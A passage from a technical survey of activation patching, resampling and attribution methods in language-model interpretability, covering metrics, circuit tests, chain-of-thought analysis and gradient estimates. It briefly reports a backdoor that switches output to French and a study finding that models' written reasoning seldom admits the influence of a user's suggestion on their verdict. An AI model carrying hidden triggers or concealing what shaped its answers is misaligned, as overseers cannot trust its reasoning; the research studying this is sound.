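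Noise remains in use despite these problems. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, follows the procedure of Meng and colleagues. Noise works with any prompt, while replacement needs a comparable subject with the same number of tokens.

### Probability, logit difference or the whole distribution

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, which is easy to understand, but equal changes in the logit difference can change it by very different amounts. With only two possible answers, a patch that raised the logit difference from −1 to +1 would raise the probability of the right one from 27% to 73%, while a patch that raised the difference from −6 to −4 would raise the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%. A component that made the same contribution in both cases would look important in the first and irrelevant in the second.

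Probability can also miss components that work against the answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. In the corrupted run, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The logit difference revealed both heads, but when measured by probability, one of them scored −0.022, which was too close to the average score for Zhang and Nanda's test to detect.

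The choice of measure even affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers for the subject's last token and for its middle tokens. Under replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total when they used probability and 1.22 times when they used the logit difference. The claim that the model recalls facts mainly at the subject's last token therefore looks stronger in a probability grid.

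The logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high score. A patch that simply damages the model may lower that score and appear to help. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately. In the Eiffel Tower example, a real restoration should raise the score for "Paris" as well as lower the score for "Rome".

A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

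KL = Σ p_clean(t) · log(p_clean(t) / p(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the two distributions match. A patch scores well if it brings the whole distribution closer to that of the clean run. This metric is useful for behaviour that can't be measured by comparing two answers, but it also includes changes irrelevant to the question, such as a shift in probability between two words for the same place.

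Later work has mostly kept the logit difference and added checks. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models pick the largest of several numbers, also records whether the intended answer becomes the top choice. At some positions in the prompt, the recovery score changed but the answer almost never did. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using such yes-or-no measures alone in a first search, because they miss components that each contribute a little.

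### One layer or several

A patch to the residual stream restores everything the earlier layers have added at that position. A patch to one feed-forward block restores only that block's contribution, which may be too small to show up clearly, so researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), for instance, includes grids in which each cell shows the joint effect of restoring ten feed-forward blocks.

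Zhang and Nanda patched the blocks at the subject's last token one layer at a time, added up the scores of the layers in each window, and compared the totals with the effect of patching the whole window at once. Joint patching gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed scores for windows of three, five and ten layers. Patching single layers showed only a weak peak at layer 15. The layers in a window may do something together that none can do alone, or patching them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them.

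Windows also make a grid look smoother than the underlying effects. With a window of five layers, neighbouring cells share four layers, so one important layer can appear as a broad band. A bright cell is therefore evidence about the whole window, not the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

### Restoring a state and removing it

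Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer in the clean run. Both conclusions apply only to the chosen pair of prompts. Even if the "Tower" state is sufficient to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the rest of the corrupted prompt still supplies the grammar and the request for a location.

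The two tests can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C, which produces the answer from the outputs of two others, A and B:

| How C works | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Remove A alone from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer is lost |
| OR: C needs either A or B | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

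A grid based only on restoration would miss A and B in the AND circuit, and a grid based only on removal would miss them in the OR circuit. OR circuits occur in practice, for instance when backup heads take over after an intervention disables the usual ones.

The backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues studied behaves much like an AND circuit in its early layers. Replacing the clean state at the last token with its corrupted counterpart eliminated the switch to French, whichever layer was patched. Restoring the clean state at layer 3 recovered only 1% of the switch. The state at that layer was therefore necessary but far from sufficient, because heads in the next few layers also depended on the other tokens of the phrase.

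Readers need to know which test a display uses, because the same score can have opposite meanings. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score the quality of answers, uses the removal test by default. A score of 1.0 there means the patch completely eliminated the model's preference, while in a restoration grid it means the patch fully restored it.

Automated searches for circuits usually rely on removal and tend to find only part of an OR circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined removal and restoration to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. It classed connections that only removal detected as AND, those that only restoration detected as OR, and those that both detected as additive, meaning that each contributes separately. Cutting connections afterwards supported the classification. Cutting one OR connection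 had little effect, cutting one AND connection did about as much damage as cutting two, and cutting a second additive connection did considerably more damage than cutting one. The two searches must return similar numbers of connections, or the method will misclassify some additive ones.

Testing one component at a time also doesn't show whether the brightest cells are sufficient together. Stöhr and colleagues therefore ranked attention heads by recovery and tested the top ones as a group. They tested necessity by replacing these heads' outputs with their averages, and sufficiency by replacing the outputs of all the other heads instead. They found that about 1% of the heads in the language part of the models drove the answers about position. Amplifying these heads' signals raised accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

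### Reading a value from a bar chart

In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) used patching to find which parts of a chart support a correct reading. They generated 500 simple bar charts and asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, for the exact values of particular bars. They also made altered versions of each chart, each with one change, such as to the bar's height, the axis scale or the legend's colour assignments. For each type of change, they patched 500 pairs for which both models had answered correctly on both versions.

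Two choices affect the scores. M compares the log probabilities of the complete answers instead of their first tokens, because a number such as 35 can take more than one token and 30 begins with the same digit. Recovery is not clipped, so scores below 0 and above 1 count in full in the averages.

To test height, Niu and colleagues altered the chart by moving the top of the bar exactly one tick on the axis. They then patched different regions of the image at the point where its tokens enter the language model. Patching the strip around the changed top gave an average recovery of 0.783 in Qwen and 0.936 in InternVL. Patching the body of the bar, which is the same in both charts, gave 0.328 in Qwen and 0.490 in InternVL. The strip scored higher than the body on about 95% of the questions in each model, although it covered fewer than half as many image tokens.

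The body's score is well above zero even though its pixels did not change. Some of its tokens may overlap the edge of the changed strip, and the part of the model that processes the image may spread information about the bar's height along its length. Including more of the surrounding image raised Qwen's scores to 0.912 for the top and 0.420 for the body. The difference between the regions is therefore more informative than either score alone.

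Repeating the patches at each layer showed how the effective positions changed with depth. After the legend's colours were swapped, patching the legend worked best in the early layers. Patching the name of the data series in the question became effective in the middle layers, and patching the final token became effective in later layers. This pattern suggests that information moves from the legend to the name, but separate patches cannot establish this because each position might affect the answer independently.

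Niu and colleagues tested whether the legend influences the answer through the series name. They restored the legend's state at an early layer, then reset the state at the series name to its corrupted value at a deeper layer. They chose the layers using 100 questions and measured the effect on another 400. The reset lowered recovery from 0.967 to 0.541 in Qwen and from 0.910 to 0.701 in InternVL. Resetting an unrelated pair of bars had no measurable effect in either model. Part of the legend's influence therefore passes through the series name, but a substantial part reaches the answer in other ways.

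Another experiment tested whether the models could combine states from different charts. One chart supplied the height of the bar and another the scale of the axis, so neither chart contained the combined answer. InternVL ranked that answer first in 99.6% of cases and Qwen in 90.8%. When both states came from a single chart, both models ranked the answer first in 99.6% of cases. Qwen's states for height and scale are therefore partly tied to the chart they came from, and a patch that mixes charts can underestimate how well those states support the answer.

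The experiments include only questions that the models answered correctly, so they show which states support a correct reading but not where a misreading begins. The charts are also much cleaner than most published ones, with fixed layouts, whole-number values and axes that start at zero.

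## Measuring dependence along a chain of thought

The landmark prompts and the bar charts each lead to one short answer, so an experimenter can patch any position and measure the same output. A chain of thought can contain thousands of predictions. If the answer is wrong, any of them could be the cause, and the effects could appear at many others.

### Why a recovery grid does not stretch to a whole trace

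The size of a full grid, with one run per token per layer, is a problem in itself. The reasoning traces (complete chains of thought) studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The model has 48 layers, so a full grid for an average trace would take about 202,000 runs.

Patching needs matching token positions, which two chains of thought rarely have, and a larger grid would not solve this. If the jacket problem has a 20% discount in one prompt and a 30% discount in the other, the prompts line up token for token, but one chain might start by working out the discount and the other by restating the question. By the hundredth token the two texts may have nothing in common. Even two runs on the same prompt diverge, because models normally choose each token at random in proportion to its probability.

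A single change can affect a chain of thought in several places. A hint might alter the choice of method at token 300, the wording of a check at token 1,500 and the answer at token 4,000. A logit difference at the last token measures only the last of these effects. By then the model has often already written its answer once, and the last prediction mostly copies it. Patching that tests only this prediction may therefore identify the copied token rather than the much earlier step that set the direction of the reasoning.

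Researchers measure dependence along a chain of thought in two ways. They can have the model generate new text many times and compare the outcomes, which shows where else the reasoning could have gone. They can also keep the text fixed and compare the model's predictions at different points to see how they differ along that particular path.

### Replacing one sentence at a time

Bogdan and colleagues let the model write new text and scored sentences instead of tokens. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They tested it on 1,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and chose 10 that it solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 in all.

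A simple way to measure a sentence's effect on the answer is to interrupt the model just before and after the sentence, force an answer each time, and compare the results. When researchers forced 100 answers at each point, sentences that carried out calculations changed the answers most. But this method misses effects that depend on later sentences. If sentence 13 contains a plan to convert a number to decimal and sentence 32 completes the conversion, the forced answers may stay wrong until sentence 32, and the method then attributes the effect of the whole plan to that sentence.

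The main measure in *Thought Anchors* therefore lets the model carry on to the end. From each point the researchers generated 100 continuations, some with the sentence S in place and some in which the model wrote a new sentence there. They then compared the final answers:

importance(S) = KL( answers with S replaced ‖ answers with S kept )

Suppose that when the model keeps the sentence, 80% of continuations end in "19" and 20% in "20", and that when it writes something else, the shares are 30% and 70%. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

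The researchers counted only replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence, because a paraphrase can't be used to measure the sentence's effect. They compared meanings with an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, and kept the pairs whose similarity was below the median for the dataset. If the model writes a sentence almost every time, few of the 100 continuations will contain a real alternative, so the estimate will be based on only those few.

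The ranking changed with this measure. Sentences that set out a plan and those that expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier step had higher average importance than calculations or recalled facts, although calculations made up about a third of all sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call the influential sentences "thought anchors".

One trace shows the difference between the two measures. The question asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model at first worked towards 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Forcing an immediate answer did not detect the importance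 of sentence 13 at all.

Resampling can also understate a sentence's importance, in a way that resembles the OR circuits described above. If the model would have caught an error later anyway, removing the sentence that caught it in the displayed trace changes few final answers. That sentence then scores close to zero even though it made the correction. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not yet handle such cases properly.

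### Attention between sentences

Resampling uses only the model's outputs. To study its internal computation, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each attention head's weights over pairs of sentences, which reduces a large token-by-token matrix to a small sentence-by-sentence one. For each sentence, they then computed how much attention it received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some, which the researchers call "receiver heads", concentrated it on a few sentences. The researchers identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

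The same heads tended to behave this way on different problems, with kurtosis scores from one half of the problems correlating at 0.67 with scores from the other half. The 16 strongest receiver heads also attended to similar sentences. The average correlation between pairs of these heads was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement is common to attention heads in general. The researchers name a sentence's position in the trace as a confounder, because it also affects how much attention the sentence gets.

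Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, which also tended to have high resampling scores. For individual sentences, however, the attention received had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with the effect on later sentences as measured by resampling. Disabling receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy more than disabling random heads did, but a sentence highlighted in an attention display still needs a causal test to establish whether it influenced later sentences.

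Attention suppression tests how much later sentences depend on an earlier one. The researchers kept the text unchanged, blocked all attention from later tokens to one sentence in every layer and head, and measured the KL divergence between the new and original predictions. They averaged this over the tokens of each later sentence to produce a grid with sentences on both axes, in which a dark cell means that blocking one sentence strongly changed the predictions for another. Because the text stays the same, the grid is meant to show direct effects, whereas resampling measures the total effect, including effects that pass through intervening sentences.

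In the binary-digit trace, this grid shows the steps of a correction. Sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its first answer of 20, is linked to sentence 43, where it notices that 20 conflicts with its new result of 19. Sentence 43 is linked to sentence 65, where the model returns to the conflict, and sentence 12 is linked to sentence 66, where it explains the mistake about leading zeros. Separate links run from the decimal value in sentence 32 to the decision to verify it in sentence 46 and the confirmation in sentence 59.

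The suppression scores and the resampling scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, the two displays will often disagree about a particular pair of sentences. Suppression also leaves a gap in the model's context, which did not happen in training, so some of the measured change may be due to the gap itself.

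### Drawing the trace as a graph

The team also released a public website that draws a trace as a graph instead of a grid. Each node is a sentence, and more important sentences have larger nodes. Dashed grey lines connect sentences when one affects the other. Hovering over a node shows the sentence's properties and lets the user compare the alternative continuations.

The lines come from a second resampling score:

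importance(S → F) = P(F appears when S is kept) − P(F appears when S is replaced)

Here F is a later sentence, and it "appears" if some sentence in the new continuation is close enough to it in meaning. If a particular check occurred in 70% of continuations with S and in 30% without it, the score would be 0.4. A negative score means S makes the later sentence less likely. A line therefore shows that one sentence changes the chance of another, possibly through several sentences in between, but not that the second follows logically from the first.

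The alternative continuations may be the most useful part for someone debugging a failed trace, since they show what the model would have done at the point where its chances of success dropped. Because the graph has no layers, it can help locate a fault in the text but not inside the model.

### Heads that follow the reasoning into the answer

After the chain of thought, many reasoning models write an answer section that repeats the solution in a tidier form. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines how this section draws on the reasoning in three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its heatmaps plot layers against heads, with colour showing the share of attention that runs from the answer back to the reasoning. The heads with the largest shares were mostly in the middle layers. As the model wrote its answer, the attention of these "reasoning-focus heads"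 moved along the chain of thought in step with it, often stopping near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had started checking its work.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using these heads to trace errors. In one example, the model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) into the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct result is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model left out the −24 and wrote "C is 0" in its chain of thought. Attention averaged over all heads pointed mainly to nearby words. One reasoning-focus head pointed to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0 and can be ignored, giving that phrase about five times the average head's weight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the cancelled r³ term with the constant.

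The text allows a simpler reading. Before it wrote "C is 0", the model had already reduced the expression to 6r² − 4r, which has no constant, so C is 0 for that expression. The model must have dropped the −24 earlier, and an attention map for the phrase "C is 0" cannot show where. A display can suggest a clear and plausible explanation even when the user has chosen the wrong token to examine.

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test for a causal link. They used pairs of questions, such as one asking whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and another asking the same about a hexagon. The models' chains of thought differed in length and format, so their tokens did not line up. The researchers therefore padded the chains to equal length and gave them the same closing phrases. They then patched only the tokens of one standard phrase that stated the result, along with a few tokens in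 the answer. In their worked example, patching the token that held the result moved the normalised logit difference by up to about 0.5. This effect faded in the middle layers, around the depth where patches at the end of the answer began to work. The pattern is consistent with a transfer of the result from the reasoning to the answer, but the experiment tests only this last step, after the model has written down its conclusion.

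### Patching a chain of thought into a direct answer

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, avoid having to match two chains of thought by comparing a run that has one with a run that has none. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model, 32 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset. In the clean run, the prompt contained an example with worked steps, and the model wrote out its own steps. In the corrupted run, the example gave only the answer, and the model answered directly. The experiment therefore concerns prompted chains of thought from a model not trained for reasoning, which are much shorter than those of a reasoning model.

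Both runs contain the phrase "The answer is". The researchers take the output of one attention head at one token of the chain of thought and insert it into the same head in the direct run, at the position just after this phrase. They repeat this for every token, layer and head. Every patch goes to the same position, so the tokens of the two runs don't need to be aligned. The drawback is that a head receives an output from the middle of a sentence at a position where it might never produce such an output itself.

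Their score, the margin recovery ratio, uses the recovery formula from single predictions. Here M is the right answer's margin, its logit minus the highest logit of any other token. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of the KL divergence that compares each of two distributions with their average. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.69.

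Scores for single tokens were noisy, so Dura and colleagues averaged them by part of speech, producing a heatmap of layers and heads for each category, such as numerals or singular nouns. Patching a single head never changed the output meaningfully, even when its score was strong compared with those of neighbouring heads. They then patched the three best-scoring heads for every part of speech together, usually about a dozen heads in total. If a head qualified under several parts of speech, they used the part of speech where it scored best.

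They ran this joint patch with activations from the same question, activations from a different question chosen at random, and random vectors. The averages over the 32 problems were as follows.

| Source of the patched activations | Margin recovery ratio | Divergence from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0.387 |
| Same question | 0.178 | 0.242 |
| Different question | 0.096 | 0.259 |
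| Random vectors | −0.003 | 0.402 |

Random vectors had no effect, so the result depends on what the activations contain. It is less clear how much of that content is reasoning about the problem. Activations from a different question, with different numbers and names, produced nearly nine tenths of the drop in divergence but only just over half of the margin recovery (0.096 against 0.178). Dura and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reusable signals that support reasoning. Some of the effect could have a simpler cause, such as a higher probability of a certain kind of number after "The answer is". Only the difference between the two margin recoveries depends on the question itself, and it is small.

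The design gives several reasons for caution. The researchers chose the heads for each problem using the same score they then reported for it. The random control also selected its best heads, but it had only one random vector per head, while the real search could choose among several parts of speech. Even the clean run answered 11 of the 32 problems incorrectly. Results also varied widely around the averages. With the heads chosen by divergence, the patch raised the probability of the answer token from 8.1% to 74.5% on one problem and lowered it from 42.9% to 5.1% on another.

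Dura and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the selected heads by setting their outputs to zero while it wrote its chain of thought. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0% with the heads chosen by divergence, and to 37.5% with the same number of random heads. Zeroing heads chosen for their response to random vectors also lowered accuracy to 12.5%, which is only four more correct answers out of 32 than with the heads chosen by divergence. Zeroing the selected heads also reduced accuracy on bare equations from 34.4% to 9.4%. The heads seem to serve arithmetic and answer formatting in general, as the researchers say, so a bright cell for one of them is poor evidence that it holds a particular step of the reasoning.

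### The time a full trace would take

Patching every head at a single token position took Dura and colleagues 29.58 seconds on one professional graphics card, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the chain. That is manageable for a few dozen tokens. A trace of 5,000 tokens would need

5,000 × 29.58 s = 147,900 s ≈ 41 hours

This figure is for a model with half a billion parameters and 336 attention heads. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Thought Anchors* has 1,920 heads. The same scan would take almost ten days on that model even if each run were as fast as on the small one, and in practice each run would be much slower.

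Resampling also takes a lot of compute, because it generates so much new text. An average trace has 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each means 14,400 continuations. If a continuation is about half as long as the full 4,208-token trace, explaining that one trace takes some 30 million new tokens. Both methods are easy to run in parallel, but neither is fast enough to let someone click on a sentence in a new trace and immediately see what depends on it.

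### Holding the response fixed

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, used gradients to narrow the search and aligned the two runs by giving both the same response. The model had to judge whether the author of a real-life anecdote was in the wrong. The anecdotes came from Scruples, a collection that includes readers' judgements on the same question. In half of the prompts, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

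The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open model from Google, and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The written reasoning seldom included an explicit acknowledgement of this influence. Im and colleagues searched 500 responses from each model to prompts with the suggestion, and found an acknowledgement in 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek. These are minimum counts because the search relied on keywords such as "user" and "suggest" and could miss other phrasings.

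To find the influence, the researchers take a response that the model wrote after one prompt and feed it back to the model after both prompts in turn. Token 500 of the response is then the same word in both runs and follows the same earlier response text. Any difference between the predictions at that point comes from the suggestion. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over the whole response, measures the suggestion's total effect, and the recovery score is

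recovery = 1 − (average KL after the patch / average KL before it)

If the average divergence were 0.050 before a patch and 0.042 after it, recovery would be 16%. This score uses every prediction in the response, unlike a logit difference at the last token, so it registers a change of tone midway through the reasoning even if the verdict stays the same. To limit computation, Im and colleagues compare only the most likely tokens at each position, which nearly always cover more than 99% of the probability.

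Testing every position was still too slow, so the researchers trained a small network, the edit module, that adds a correction to the residual stream at one middle layer. It is trained to make the predictions after one prompt resemble those after the other. They then scored each correction with integrated gradients, a gradient-based attribution method. To check the scores, they removed single corrections, using the five highest-scoring ones and five random ones. Within a response, the median rank correlation between score and actual effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, which confirmed that the scores were informative. The correlation was lower across all the tokens of a response, so the faint parts of the attribution map deserve less trust than the bright ones.

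High scores fell on unexpected tokens. In Gemma, the token that most often ranked among the top 5% of scores was a four-space indentation, with 29.5% of its occurrences in that group. Line breaks, bold markers, and the words "wrong" and "author" from the question also scored highly. Words typical of reasoning, such as "analyze", were not among the tokens that most often scored highly.

For DeepSeek, the list of top tokens includes the full stop and the comma because they are so common. Only 5.3% of full stops and 4.3% of commas scored in the top 5%, which is about what chance would produce, so the list is weak evidence about punctuation. Words from the question scored in the top 5% much more often, including 34.1% of the occurrences of "wrong" and 22.8% of those of "author".

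Because the edit module is added to the model, its corrections could work through positions that the model itself does not use. Im and colleagues therefore used the original model, patching real activations from one run into the other. They patched the question that follows the suggestion, the filler tokens in the response (whitespace for Gemma, line breaks and punctuation for DeepSeek), or both. Patching the filler tokens alone recovered 11.4% in Gemma, and patching the question alone recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching both recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Each of these patches recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

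### What recovering under a fifth of the effect supports

These results establish that the question and filler positions hold information about the suggestion, and that the model uses this information while it reasons. The activations came from the model's own runs, the text was identical, and random positions did worse. The written reasoning could not have supplied this finding, since one of the models almost never mentions the suggestion's influence.

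More than 80% of the measured effect remained after the whitespace positions were patched. Some of it presumably runs through other positions in the response. Some may come directly from the suggestion, because later tokens can still attend to the prompt, which either contains the suggestion or omits it. Redundancy could also hide part of the patched positions' contribution, since restoring one copy of the information changes little if the model stores it elsewhere too. The result therefore does not show that whitespace is responsible for 16% of the suggestion's influence and that the other 84% is located elsewhere.

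The percentages are also easy to misread, because for small differences KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in probabilities. If a patch moved every prediction the same fraction f of the way towards its target, recovery would be about 1 − (1 − f)². A recovery of 16.2% would then correspond to moving about 8% of the way, and 19.3% to about 10%. The same averages could come from a patch that fully restored the predictions in a few places and changed nothing elsewhere. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the display shows the change at each token.

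Im and colleagues provide such displays for selected examples, with coloured responses and lists of the words whose probabilities changed most. Some changes bear on the judgement. For example, after the patch that removed the suggestion's influence, Gemma became more likely to write that it would "determine" whether the author was in the wrong, and less likely to write that it would "choose". Other changes are hard to connect with the judgement, such as the largest ones in a DeepSeek example, a rise of 25.6 percentage points for "Okay" and a fall of 23.7 points for "Hmm". Both kinds of change count towards recovery, so the share of the KL divergence that a patch recovers does not indicate the share of wrong verdicts it would correct.

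The random comparison is also limited because it matches the number of tokens but not their position or type. The question comes directly after the suggestion, so information about the suggestion is likely to be strong there. Patching random words from the same part of the prompt, or other common tokens from the response, would be a harder test. The method also relies on a fixed response generated under one of the two prompts. If the suggestion would lead the model to an entirely different argument, the method can detect a higher probability for the first word of that argument but cannot follow the rest.

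### Patching before the model starts to reason

Researchers can also patch the input, let the model write its whole chain of thought, and record only the final outcome. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, did this with models that judge solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, such as a missing step or steps in random order. Models that solved such problems almost perfectly often failed to notice the flaws. The best of nine leading models, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4% of the solutions as flawed, and GPT-5 only 51.6%. Sun and colleagues suspected that a correct final answer biases the model towards approval.

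To test this on four open models, they took flawed solutions that a model had approved and made copies with a final answer that was too high by one. They saved the activations at the answer's tokens in each copy, patched them into the run with the original solution, and had the model write its evaluation. The two inputs differ only in that number, so the positions to patch are easy to match, and the evaluations that follow can differ freely. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped from valid to invalid.

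| Model | Answer changed in the text | All layers patched | One layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

In three of the four models, patching all layers had nearly the same effect as changing the text. This confirms that the answer influences the verdict, but it doesn't show which layers are involved. The single-layer patches provide evidence about depth, because changing the answer's representation at just one layer flipped a substantial share of verdicts. For each model, the researchers chose the layer where a probe for valid reasoning was most accurate.

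Patching a layer either flips a solution's verdict or leaves it unchanged, so the results suit a grid with layers on one axis and individual solutions on the other, with a mark in each cell where the verdict flipped. The grid shows whether a solution's verdict flips at many layers or only one, which an average flip rate would hide. It needs a comparison with repeated unpatched runs, because a model that samples its reasoning can change its verdict between runs without any intervention.

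To see what happened in the evaluation between the patch and the verdict, which the flips alone do not show, Sun and colleagues applied probes at ten points along each chain of thought. In GPT-oss-20B, when the model went on to approve a flawed solution, the probe's estimated probability that the reasoning was valid started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. After the patch, the estimate started higher but fell quickly as the evaluation went on.

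## Attribution maps and attribution graphs

Attribution methods estimate the effects of many patches at once, usually from gradients. Their results appear as heatmaps that resemble recovery grids, as text with the influential words shaded, or as graphs that link one internal feature to the next.

### Estimating a whole grid from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, starts from the same clean and corrupted runs as activation patching. Let M(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, when one cell of the corrupted run holds the activation a. Patching that cell changes the measure by M(a_clean) − M(a_corrupted). If M were a straight line between the two activations, this change would equal the distance between them times the slope:

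estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M(a_corrupted)

The gradient ∇M gives the slope of M with respect to each number in the activation, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The result is the first-order term of a Taylor series. The omitted terms describe how the slope changes between the two activations.

Filling the grid takes three passes, regardless of the number of cells. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass through the corrupted run gives the gradient for every cell.

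The estimate fails where the slope changes a lot. Suppose the activation is a single number and M(a) = tanh(a), an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1 and −1. If a is 3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the clean run, the patch lowers M from 0.995 to 0, a change of about −1.0. But the slope at 3 is only about 0.0099, so

estimated effect = (0 − 3) × 0.0099 ≈ −0.03

The cell would look almost blank even though patching it has a large effect. If the two runs are swapped, the slope at 0 is 1 and the estimate is 3, about three times the true change.

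Attention can flatten out in the same way when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. Small changes to its queries and keys then hardly move the weights, although a large change could redirect the head completely. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify this as one source of false negatives, which are components that matter but score near zero. Another source is cancellation between positive and negative effects. For queries and keys, their improved method recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after that.

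### Correcting the estimate

Integrated gradients takes the slope at several points between the two activations and averages the results:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · average of ∇M along the line between them

With enough points, this equals the exact effect of the patch. In the tanh example, the slopes at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are about 0.027, 0.181 and 0.786. Their average is 0.331, and multiplying it by −3 gives −0.99, which is almost exactly the patch's true effect.

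The drawback is cost, because isolating one component requires a separate series of passes in which only that component changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the cost of using ten points per attention head at about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task in models with 8 billion parameters or more. They propose adding the second term of the Taylor series instead:

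correction = ½ · δᵀHδ, where δ = a_clean − a_corrupted

H is a matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. The correction takes one extra backward pass per component, and for large changes it can be split into several smaller steps. Zhang and Wang tested it by comparing estimates with exact patches for the five attention heads with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task uses sentences like the one about John and Mary.

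| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and made the estimates worse. Every method still had large errors on factual prompts. With ten-point integrated gradients, the error on these prompts in Pythia-410M was still 64%, although this method should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. These errors suggest either very abrupt changes along the path or a mismatch between the estimate and the patch it should approximate.

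A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a warning sign. In the tanh example, the correction moves the estimate only from −0.03 to −0.12, but that change is about three times the original estimate, which shows that neither number is reliable. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging components where the ratio of the correction to the original estimate exceeds 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

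Errors of this kind can change which components stand out in a heatmap. For example, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large as they should be.

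Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components exactly and use the errors in their attribution patching estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign, so adding the sample's median error to the other estimates improves most of them. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave average errors 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to patch the highest-scoring components exactly.

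Exact patching of only the brightest cells in an attribution heatmap would miss false negatives, which are components with low scores but large effects. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of low-scoring components to estimate how large an effect the heatmap could have missed.

### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

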